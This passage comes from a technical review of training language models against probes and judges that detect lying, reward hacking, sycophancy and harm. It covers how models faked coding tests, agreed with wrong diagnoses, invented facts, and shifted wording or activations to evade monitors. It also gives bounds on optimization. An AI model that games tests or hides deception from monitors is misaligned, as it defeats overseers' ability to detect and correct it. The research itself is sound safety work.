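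The probes also remained usable. On the trained model's own activations, 85% of the detection probes' flags were correct, and they caught 56% of hallucinations. To test the reward probes, which training had optimized against, Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 responses, once from the original model's activations and once from the trained model's. The corrections succeeded about equally often. This result came from a single run, and it mainly shows that the activations had not drifted in a way that mattered to the probes. Training did not reward such drift, because the reward was computed from a frozen copy of the model. The comparison also can't detect responses whose wording earned an undeserved high score, since they would score high on either model's activations. Choosing by probe score still improved the corrections slightly after training, which is better evidence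 against that problem, though Gemini both judged the corrections and supplied the labels.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behavior was easier for the model than evading the probe, but they say more optimization might reverse this. Their run doesn't settle whether it would, because the share of successful corrections was still rising when training stopped.

### A coding task where the model can fake the tests

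Wong, Engels and Nanda published a less favorable test in December 2025, in the blog post *Steering RL Training*. They studied reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is computed. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on programming problems, with a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correctly formatted code. The flaw was that the model could define its own version of the function that ran the tests. A detector for this hack isn't quite a truth detector, but presenting broken code as code that passes is close to lying.

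With no detector, the model found the flaw within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained models exploited it in 79% of test answers. The researchers then subtracted 3 from the reward whenever a detector flagged an answer. They compared a linear probe, whose score they did not differentiate, with a simulated detector that was given the correct verdict but returned the wrong one 10% of the time. The probe was right about 80% of the time during training, yet none of its three runs ended in hacking. One of the simulated detector's three runs did, and the average hacking rate across the three was 15%.

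The two accuracy figures measure different things, so the result is less paradoxical than it sounds. No run with the probe penalty contained more than three hacked answers out of about 51,000, so nearly all the probe's mistakes must have been false alarms on honest code. Its 80% accuracy therefore means that it flagged about a fifth of honest answers, and doesn't measure how many hacks it would have missed. The simulated detector missed one hack in ten. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have responded to precursors of hacking. That is possible, but with three runs each, the difference between no failures and one could also be luck.

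The simulated detector's errors were random, so evasion can't explain its failure. It caught 90% of hacks, but a caught hack received a reward of 0.5 and a missed one 3.5, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest failure received at most 0.5, so the reward still favored hacking over failing honestly.

There were signs of evasion elsewhere. In the runs where hacking emerged, the detectors lost about 16 points of accuracy between the first and last steps. In two of these runs, one with a probe and one with a language model as judge, the answers had changed in ways that seemed to help hacks get past the detector. Both runs discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them.

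### Ten runs instead of three

In the follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the same model for twice as many steps, with ten runs per setting and probes that read live activations. Contrary to the earlier main result, most runs with a probe penalty ended in hacking. The resulting models solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained one.

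The main difference seems to be the probe's training data. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of the same hacks it would face. The follow-up's standard probe was trained on general examples of deception and sycophancy, which is closer to a developer's position. On a test set, it caught 51% of hacks and flagged 10% of other answers. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs, it caught 92% in testing and suppressed hacking during training, much as in 2025. They appear to have run this comparison on a somewhat easier set of problems, which may have helped.

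To see how hacks got past the standard probe, the researchers scored the same answers twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. In every run, the wording changed first, as the model began to write hacks that passed even on the original model's activations. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original would therefore have missed them too. The trained model's activations shifted only after hacking had become dominant, and by the end this shift lowered the probe's score by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

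The policy gradient caused that shift indirectly, and the shift doesn't look like a general by-product of training. Wong and colleagues fitted probes at five layers with the same data but used only the layer 22 probe to penalize the model. The scores fell sharply at layer 22 and somewhat at layer 18, stayed flat at layer 9, and rose slightly at two later layers. When they discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them, the activations did not shift, though in some runs the model still hacked through wording alone.

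In one run, the detector got worse even though the model never took up hacking. The researchers had set the threshold so low that the probe flagged about 60% of answers at first, all of them false alarms. Over 400 steps, the activations shifted and the false alarms fell almost to zero. By then the probe caught 48% of hacks collected from other runs, down from 89%, and a developer watching only the model's answers would not have noticed.

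When the developer used a perfect detector only to discard answers, the model still started hacking in four of ten runs. The detector removed every hack, but it passed answers that tampered with the tests and also happened to solve the problem. These earned the full reward, so the model learned to tamper, even on problems it couldn't solve. Best-of-n with a perfect detector can't cause this, because choosing an answer to one prompt doesn't change how the model answers the next.

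Detectors with random errors did at least as well as real ones of the same accuracy, because random errors contain no pattern for the model to learn. Some of the patterns that models did learn also worked against other detectors. In three runs against a language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%.

### How easy an honest answer has to be

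One proposed explanation for these mixed results is that reward pressure produces honesty when the model can easily find an honest answer that earns a good reward, and evasion when it can't. The rewards in the coding task allow a more exact version. Let s be the share of honest attempts that solve the problem, t and f the detector's true and false positive rates, c the reward for passing the tests and p the penalty. Leaving out the small reward for formatting, an honest attempt earns cs − pf on average and a hack earns c − pt. Honesty pays better if

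p(t − f) > c(1 − s).

When the penalty equals the reward, as in the basic setup, this becomes s > (1 − t) + f, so the share of problems the model solves must exceed the sum of the detector's two error rates.

| Detector | Solve rate needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on the same hacks | about 13% |
| Simulated detector, 90% accurate | 20% |
| Probe trained on general deception | about 59% |

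The model solved about 20% of the training problems at the start. This rate is high enough with the first probe and far too low with the last, which matches the outcomes. It is exactly at the boundary for the simulated detector of 2025, so one failure in three runs is unsurprising.

The calculation is only a guide to whether hacking starts, because t falls once the model learns which hacks pass the detector. GRPO also compares answers to the same problem, so averages over all problems can be misleading. On problems where the model never succeeds, s is zero, and honesty earns more reward than hacking only if the penalty exceeds c/(t − f), which is 1.25 times the reward for the simulated detector and about 2.4 times for the general probe. But when Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and scaled it to the probe's exact score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that scored low on the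 probe.

Hacking was less common on easier problems. With no detector, all ten runs hacked on the standard set, but only six of ten did on a set where the model initially solved 49% of the problems. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 4% of the time. When hacking appeared on the easier set, it began about 70 steps later on average than on the standard set. Doubling the length of training changed almost nothing, so the other four runs were not just slower to start hacking. Runs with probes and judges showed the same trend.

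A second task shows that a generous reward for honesty isn't enough if the model can't earn it often. Qwen answered patients' questions, each followed by a suggested diagnosis that was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned 1, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5. Unaided, the model answered correctly only about 25% of the time, while always agreeing could earn an average of 0.75, so it learned to agree. A basic probe penalty made no difference. With easier questions, a lower threshold, and flagged answers discarded instead of penalized, sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. The probe was still crude, flagging 75% of sycophantic answers and 48% of the others in testing at the new threshold.

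The third task fits less well. Qwen wrote short biographies and earned a double reward for detail, which it exploited by inventing facts. Before training, only 23% of its claims were supported. Models trained without the double reward reached 49%, but their biographies would have earned at most about 1.8 under the flawed scoring, compared with 2.4 for the invented ones. The model couldn't provide honest detail because it didn't know the facts. The probe caught 68% of invented answers in testing but only about 30% of those that emerged in training, and the improved setup cut hacking by only 9 points. Using easier biographies made the probe's results slightly worse. A stronger language-model judge with a lower threshold did eliminate the hacking. In the inequality, a large enough t − f can make up for a small s, so the availability of honest answers can't be the whole explanation.

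Prasad and colleagues also used probes to reduce invented facts, and succeeded. Their model could always earn a good reward honestly by withdrawing a claim it couldn't correct, while the biography task gave no reward for admitting ignorance. But Prasad and colleagues also used a larger model, a frozen copy of it, and probes trained on a huge number of labels from the same task. Rewarding Qwen for leaving out facts it doesn't know, while keeping the same weak probe, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the lack of such a reward.

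## Backpropagating through the probe

Reinforcement learning treats the detector's score as a fixed number attached to each answer. Under gradient pressure, the developer instead adds a probe's score to the training loss and backpropagates through the probe. The gradient acts on the model's activations before it acts on its answers.

### What the gradient changes

Write θ for the model's weights, h(θ) for the activations the probe reads, and λ for the importance the developer gives the probe. The loss is

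L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ·s, with s = σ(w·h(θ) + b).

L_task covers everything else the model trains on, such as predicting text or staying close to the original model. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to a single weight θᵢ is

∂L/∂θᵢ = ∂L_task/∂θᵢ + λ·s(1 − s)·(w·∂h/∂θᵢ).

The last factor measures how far a small change in θᵢ moves the activations along w. Weights in layers above the probe don't affect h, so their gradient comes only from the task loss.

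The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 for an answer that scores 0.5 but only 0.001 for one that scores 0.999. The lies that the probe flags most confidently therefore get about 1/250 of the gradient that a borderline answer gets. Some researchers avoid this by penalizing the sum w·h + b directly until it falls below a chosen value.

The derivation holds the words of the answer fixed, so the gradient trains the model to represent those words differently. The probe's term alone changes the answers only as a side effect, because later layers use the same activations to choose the next word. A developer who also wants to make low-scoring answers more probable can add the policy gradient from the previous section.

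### A toy example

Suppose w has length 2 and w·h + b is 3 for some lie, which gives a score of 0.95. Lowering the sum by 6, to −3, reduces the score to 0.05. The shortest way to do this is to move h directly against w by a distance of 6/2 = 3. If h has length 100, that distance is 3% of its length, in one direction among several thousand.

Later layers can compensate for the move. Let u be the direction of w, scaled to length 1. Suppose the next layer computes Mh + c. It now receives h − 3u instead of h, and changing c to c + 3Mu restores the old result exactly. The model then writes the same lies with the same probabilities, so its KL divergence from the original is zero, but the probe passes them all. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this and may even encourage it, because restoring the old output lowers the penalty.

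If training moves true answers by the same amount as lies, only the threshold needs changing. But training can move only the lies, and then the ranking fails too. A second direction at right angles to w may still separate lies from truths, and both the later layers and a new probe could use it.

The move may also have little effect on other existing probes. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle. If a second probe's weights have length 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.25 with w, a move of length 3 lowers its sum by only 2 × 3 × 0.25 = 1.5. A lie whose sum started at 3 on both probes now scores 0.05 on the first and 0.82 on the second.

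### When the gradient could make a model honest

Gradient pressure can produce honesty if the later layers use the component along w to produce the lie and the network has no easy way to encode the same information elsewhere. Suppose the later layers produce a false answer if and only if w·h + b is positive. The move of 3 then changes the lie into a true answer, even if the model has never produced that answer in training.

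A probe can be accurate without detecting anything that helps produce the lie. Kumar's probes, for example, seem to have relied partly on incidental cues of style, and removing such a cue could leave the lie intact. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from Goodfire, found a related problem in an image classifier that identified birds by their backgrounds. They penalized how strongly the classifier's output depended on a direction in its activations that represented the background. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 90% when that direction was the difference between the average activations for land and water backgrounds, and about 80% when it came from a logistic probe. The best direction for detecting a feature may therefore not be the best one to train on.

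Fel and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, which normally becomes more sycophantic during DPO. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level, and the model retained nearly all the benefits of DPO. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new probe still separated the two classes perfectly. The penalty applies to the output's dependence on the feature rather than to the probe's score, so the model can keep representing the feature.

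Fel and colleagues also completely blocked a direction that carried an unwanted feature in a two-layer linear network, then continued training. The network immediately began to encode the feature along another direction that its output layer already read. The initial rate was proportional to how much the feature would have helped with the task. By this account, training will tend to rebuild the blocked signal if the task loss rewards lying, but not if lying has no effect on the loss.

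### Toxicity experiments with a small model

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared backpropagating through a probe with using the probe only to rank answers. They used the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 without alignment training. The model replied to toxic comments from a public dataset, and a text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not. Wehner and Fritz then fitted each probe to the average activations of 500 replies at layer 20.

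In the supervised method, the model learned to predict 10,000 comments, and the loss included the probe's toxicity estimate, with λ = 1. The gradient ran through the probe, whose weights stayed frozen. Because people, not the model, had written the comments, the probe's term could only change how the model represented them. The preference method didn't backpropagate through the probe. The model wrote five replies to each prompt, and DPO trained it to prefer the reply with the lowest probe score to the one with the highest.

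One control used ordinary supervised training, and the other used DPO on the text classifier's rankings. The last three columns give AUROCs after training. Held-out probes come from separate data and were not used in training, while new probes are fitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
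| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 22 to 23% of the replies were toxic. Compared with ordinary supervised training, backpropagating through one probe lowered that probe's AUROC by 0.032 and the held-out probes' by 0.010. New probes did at least as well as in the control run. This resembles the narrow damage in the toy example, and the average cosine similarity between the probes was 0.25. Wehner and Fritz suspect that training mostly lowered all the scores without changing their order, and that a lower threshold would therefore restore much of the accuracy.

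But the pressure hardly changed what the model wrote. The drop from 38% to 35% is three replies in 100, which could easily be chance. In a separate comparison, Wehner and Fritz averaged ten probes and raised λ from 1 to 1,000, but toxicity stayed between 36% and 42%, compared with 40% without a probe. A penalty that large should have dominated the loss, so the model probably lowered the probes' scores without writing differently. The factor s(1 − s) may also have weakened the gradient.

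The largest losses of accuracy in the table came from DPO with the text classifier, which used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO on probe scores gives the model an incentive to keep the features the probe reads. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the new probes had too few toxic replies to learn from, since only 11% of replies were toxic by then. The new probes did worse than the old held-out ones, 0.770 against 0.866, which would be odd if the signal had merely moved. Each result also comes from a single run, and Wehner and Fritz describe the measurements as noisy.

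Truth detectors could lose more accuracy under the same pressure than these toxicity probes did. A text classifier can recognize an insult from its words, and representing it as an insult should help a model predict how the text continues. But whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, so the same sentence could be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. A model might be able to drop the signal that a truth detector reads without getting worse at predicting text.

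### Training a model to lie more detectably

The gradient can also run in the opposite direction, to make lies easier to detect. The LessWrong post *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) describes trying this with Llama 3.1 8B. The "most forbidden technique" is a nickname for training against interpretability tools. The author fitted a probe to role-play scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie, then fine-tuned the model on the same examples to reduce the probe's classification error. This pushes the activations of deceptive answers along w and those of honest answers against it. A KL term kept the model close to the original. In earlier runs without it, the model soon stopped writing coherent text.

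The probe became more accurate on role-play examples held back from training, but less accurate on two other sets of lies, one of factual statements after an instruction to be dishonest and one of situations with an incentive to lie. It had already failed on a third kind, about insider trading, before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Halving the rank from 64 to 32 recovered only some of the lost accuracy on other lies.

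The author gives odds of five to one that the model had learned to mark some feature of the role-play dataset that isn't meaningfully connected to deception. Gradient descent can train the model to write along w any feature that separates the labelled examples, so the improvement doesn't show that the probe now detects deception itself. A reader suggested repeating the experiment with a random direction instead of a trained probe. If that worked as well, the improvement would show only that the model can be trained to write the dataset's labels along any chosen direction.

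The experiment used one small model, and the author describes the work as mainly a learning project. The result is still useful evidence that gradient pressure can make a probe less general, even when the developer wants the model to be easy to read.

### Frozen and updated probes

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used probes as the only signal of what the model should stop doing. The model wrote answers, and the loss penalized every token until its probe score, w·h + b, fell below −1. A KL term limited changes to the model's outputs on ordinary instructions. The researchers froze the probe in one version and, in another, refitted it after each model update to the new activations on the same labelled texts.

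They compared frozen probes with probes updated during training, using harmful requests and a Llama and a Mistral model that usually complied. With frozen probes, the probe's loss fell to zero, but a judge's harmfulness score for the answers never fell below 0.40, where 1 is the worst. The activations of harmful and harmless answers had both moved against w and stayed separable, as in the toy example. Updated probes rotated by up to 90 degrees during training, and harmfulness fell much further. The models still rarely refused, but often reinterpreted the request as something harmless or produced broken text.

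In their honesty experiment, Libon and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3 against updated deception probes at 16 layers. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, which check whether a model under pressure contradicts its answers to neutral questions. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several per layer. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained one objected that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

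Libon and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest honesty on these same prompts, so the scores are somewhat too high. But with 100 prompts, a rise of 28 points is about four times the standard error, so luck can't explain most of it. This is the clearest evidence that backpropagating through deception probes can make a model more honest. Apart from the updating, it probably helped that no part of the loss rewarded lying, whereas Wehner and Fritz's supervised task rewarded the model for predicting toxic text.

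After this training, new linear probes could still separate honest from dishonest answers, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the dataset that supplied their examples. On MASK, probes fitted to the same examples reached only 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 on the original model. The signal was therefore already weak on the lies that training reduced, and training weakened it only slightly.

### Narrow or broad damage

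Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that researchers should study this kind of training rather than treat it as forbidden. In the discussion, one commenter guessed that backpropagating through a probe would most likely disable only that probe, while evasion learned by reinforcement learning would generalize to more probes. Others were more worried about backpropagation.

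There is some reason to believe the commenter's guess. Backpropagation follows w exactly, so it can lower the score with a small move that barely changes other probes' scores. Reinforcement learning has to find answers that score well, and wording that gets past one detector may also get past others.

Fel and colleagues compared the two kinds of pressure. In one task, Qwen3.5-9B solved number puzzles and could cheat by reading a forbidden file that contained the target. In another, which extended Libon and colleagues' work, they trained Mistral and Llama models against harmful answers. The table shows the original probe's accuracy after 150 updates on the puzzles and after 50 on harmful answers.

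| Task and measure | Before training | Gradient through the probe | Score used only as a reward | New probe after gradient pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

Ordinary fine-tuning explains little of the damage. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with no probe in the loss can also make old probes less accurate, and that retraining the probes recovers most of the lost accuracy. But in the harmfulness task, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.87 when Fel and colleagues trained without a penalty on harm. When they added the probe's gradient to a run that otherwise used a frozen copy of the model, the AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.67 on Mistral and by 0.10 to 0.74 on Llama.

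The loss used a probe at layer 19, but original probes at other layers also lost accuracy, from about layer 6 upwards, which was a wider effect than the commenter expected. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original layer 19 probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes still reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Backpropagation can thus disable existing probes at many layers while leaving the signal available to new ones. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes lost much less accuracy, but the pressure in their experiment was weak.

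The activations also moved much further than in the toy example. Training through the probe made them longer, and some grew to more than twice their usual length, at which point the training code excluded them from the loss. A low probe loss can therefore mean that the activations have left the range where the penalty applies.

For reinforcement learning, the evidence depends on what the other detectors take as input. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, the activation shift was concentrated near the layer whose probe set the penalty, so the damage was narrow. But training against one language-model judge also made three judges that weren't used in training much less accurate, which supports the commenter's guess for detectors that take text as input. A probe on a frozen copy of the model could lose accuracy in the same way.

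The table can't settle this dispute, because Fel and colleagues measured the original probe on a fixed set of answers. This detects changes in how the model represents those answers, but not new wording that gets past the probe. Testing old probes on the lies that each trained model still tells would capture both. In the harmfulness task, at least, evasive wording doesn't seem to have hidden much harmful content. A separate judge scored the selected models' answers at about 0.01 for harmfulness when the reward was computed on a frozen copy, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 after backpropagation. However, the rewarded models refused more safe requests, 14 to 20% compared with 2 to 10%, and each result comes from one run.

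Backpropagating through a probe could in principle make every linear probe less accurate. In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly fitted a new direction to an unwanted feature and blocked that direction. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a signal that a linear probe could detect. When they did it every ten steps or more often, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variation, while a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network still used the feature, but in a form that depended on products with other features.

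The language models showed little sign of this. Nonlinear probes beat new linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC, about as much as in the control run. But blocking a direction completely is harsher than penalizing a score, and the longest of these runs lasted only 400 updates.

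## Whether bits of selection or KL divergence predict the damage

Fel and colleagues compared gradient pressure with reward pressure after equal numbers of updates, but one update through the probe may apply much more optimization than one update from a reward. A fairer comparison needs a common measure of how much optimization each method applies. If that measure also predicted how far the detector can still be trusted, a developer could set a limit and stop there. The main candidates are bits of selection, KL divergence and the rise in the detector's own score.

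### Bits, nats and detector score

A developer who trains 16 models and keeps the one with the best verdict applies log₂ 16 = 4 bits of selection. This happens once, however many answers the model later writes. If the developer instead draws 16 answers to every prompt and keeps the best, each answer adds log 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats of KL divergence, or about 1,835 nats over 1,000 separate prompts.

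The KL divergence of 1.84 nats is 2.65 bits, which is still less than the 4 bits of selection. Bits of selection are the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which the choice can make any kind of candidate more common, which is 16 here. KL divergence is lower because it averages the logarithm of each kept candidate's own factor, and most of those factors are below 16.

The same amount of selection also distributes errors differently depending on whether it chooses among answers or among models. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is bad but outscores every good one. Best-of-16 then picks a bad candidate about 15% of the time. If the candidates are answers, about 15% of the kept answers are bad, but if they are models, the developer has a 15% chance of releasing one with the flaw in everything it writes.

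KL divergence can overstate the detector's influence. If ordinary training moved all 16 models about 20 nats from the original, the chosen one will also be about 20 nats away, although the detector contributed only 4 bits of selection. KL divergence also may not reflect how much feedback the detector gave, since a reinforcement learning run can use over 100,000 verdicts and end only a few nats from the starting model. Bits of selection don't apply to gradient pressure, because it doesn't choose among candidates.

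Developers also need to check whether a reported KL divergence is per token or per answer. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a KL divergence of 20 nats from the reference.

The rise in the detector's average score is easy to measure and excludes changes that don't affect the detector. However, it can only be compared across uses of the same detector, and it may come from honest answers or from lies that the detector misses.

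### Gold and proxy reward models

Independent labels are expensive, which makes it hard to measure how quickly optimization ruins a score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by replacing human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores defined which answers were good. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, 90% of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Here the proxy corresponds to a truth detector and the gold model to a source of independent labels.

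The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted these laws to the change in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly it later falls behind. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

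For best-of-n, setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If best-of-n peaks at 100 draws, the first law predicts that the kept answers become no better than random ones only after about five million draws.

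Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and then tested it on up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. It fitted well, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. KL divergence was also informative in other comparisons within one method. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning runs with different KL penalties had the same gold score at the same KL divergence, so the penalty acted much like stopping early. This may be why a strong penalty kept Cundy and Gleave's model honest with a mediocre detector, though Gao and colleagues warn that their result could depend on other training settings.

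### Why KL compares methods badly

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is an inadequate measure for comparing methods. In best-of-n, KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced.

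Some of that movement has nothing to do with the reward. If a model begins every answer with a greeting that it used to give once in a thousand answers, the KL divergence is at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, even if its answers are just as honest as before. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter important behavior while adding little KL divergence.

The two methods looked more alike, though not identical, when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but later reached a higher peak. They also found no formula that predicted the proxy score well from KL divergence. A developer can therefore use the detector's score to compare two methods after optimization, but can't easily predict how much optimization will produce a given score.

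Part of the gap between the scores is noise. If a detector's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and noise makes up a quarter of the variance, then a quarter of every apparent gain is noise. True quality still rises with the score in this case, so noise alone can't explain its eventual fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers outside the range the proxy was trained on.

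The smooth curves that Gao and colleagues fitted describe average quality and may not reveal rare failures. In the example of one evasive lie in a thousand answers, a curve fitted to the first 1.40 nats of best-of-n would show a great success. But each further nat makes evasive lies about 2.7 times as common, until they fill much of the output. Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy.

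### Later laws for preference training and data

Direct alignment methods, such as DPO, don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on summarizing Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of the KL constraint. The gold score was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to reference summaries.

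This share also tended to rise and then fall as KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the data barely distinguish the two formulas.

Model size mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues. Under the same constraint, the smallest model moved much further from its reference and got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the methods. In direct alignment, the model being trained also serves as the reward model, so a small model is also a small proxy. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no link between how accurately DPO's implicit reward predicted preferences and how good the trained model's summaries were. A developer who trains with DPO on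 a detector's labels therefore can't substitute training accuracy for independent checks.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the amount of training data for the proxy limits what optimization can achieve. They model the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The data consist of M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. If K is the KL budget, no policy can raise average quality by more than

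σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. A policy can at best choose the best relevant answer among them, since it has learned nothing about the rest. A larger KL budget K stops helping once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, and Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K and the data together. More data helps slowly, and with p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the ceiling by only 37%.

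The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average gold score over a range of n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a constant plus a multiple of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, but a formula with log M explained 99.0%, so those results don't show that the square root is needed. Tests with the larger proxies and noise-free labels did favor the square root. The second procedure they tested reweighted a fixed pool of sampled answers, so they have not tested the law on trained policies.

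The law could permit far too much optimization if used as a rule for truth detectors. If 1,000 labelled examples counted as 1,000 comparisons, the limit of log M would be 6.9 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 2,700 draws. In the example with evasive lies, the kept answer would then be an evasive lie 93% of the time. The law describes a proxy that lacks data about the answers it scores. A probe trained on generic lies may also have systematic errors, which more examples of the same lies might not correct.

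### The square-root bound

A different approach is to ask for the worst that a given KL divergence allows. Let e(y) be the detector's error on answer y, meaning how much more honest it rates the answer than the answer really is. The errors are sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, on answers from the reference policy,

log(average of e^(t(e − m))) ≤ t²σ²/2 for every t,

where m is the average error. Normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ meet this condition exactly, and any bounded error meets it for some σ.

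A standard inequality links averages under two policies to the KL divergence between them. For any t > 0,

t × (rise in average error) ≤ KL + log(average of e^(t(e − m))) ≤ KL + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2·KL)/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives

rise in average error ≤ σ√(2·KL).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this result to bound how much reward any alignment method can gain at a given KL divergence. The result also holds for a detector's error, because the proof doesn't depend on what the quantity means or on whether selection or training produced the new policy. The bound is 1.67σ at best-of-10 and 3.44σ at best-of-1,000.

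The right σ is hard to determine. Suppose the error is 1 for an evasive lie and 0 for any other answer, and one ordinary answer in a thousand is an evasive lie. The standard deviation is 0.032, but the smallest σ that satisfies the condition is 0.27. At 1.40 nats, the limit on the increase in evasive lies is 45 percentage points with the correct σ. A developer who used the standard deviation instead would calculate a limit of about 5 points, which a policy can easily exceed. The developer can't find the right σ from an ordinary sample, because it depends on answers that may be too rare to appear there.

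If a score lies between 0 and R, a version of the bound without σ applies. The average score can rise by at most R√(KL/2), as Aminian and colleagues note for rewards. For a yes-or-no property such as "this answer is an evasive lie", this limit reaches 100% at 2 nats, so it does not constrain best-of-n beyond about 19 draws.

### The same bound for choosing among runs

Choosing among k finished runs has a similar bound. Russo and Zou, in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015), studied analysts who compute many estimates and report the one that looks best. Their bound replaces KL divergence with the mutual information between the errors and the choice, which measures how strongly the choice depends on the errors. If the analyst chooses without looking at the estimates, the mutual information is zero and so is the bias. A choice among k options can carry at most log k nats, so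 the average error of the chosen run is at most

σ_run√(2·log k)

higher than that of a typical run. Here σ_run is the sub-Gaussian scale of the detector's error on a whole run, such as the gap between its flag rate and the rate one would expect from the model's real honesty. The factor is 2.35 for 16 runs and 3.03 for 100.

In the earlier example of 20 checkpoints with a long-run flag rate of 10%, testing each on 500 prompts gave a standard error of 1.34 percentage points. Under the bound, the lowest observed rate averages at least 6.7%, and the actual average was about 7.5%. Testing on more prompts shrinks this kind of error.

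However, if one run in a hundred produces a model whose lies the detector misses, σ_run has to be large enough to account for that run, no matter how many prompts the developer uses. As with single answers, the standard deviation across the runs a developer happens to have trained may be much too small.

### How heavy tails break the guarantee

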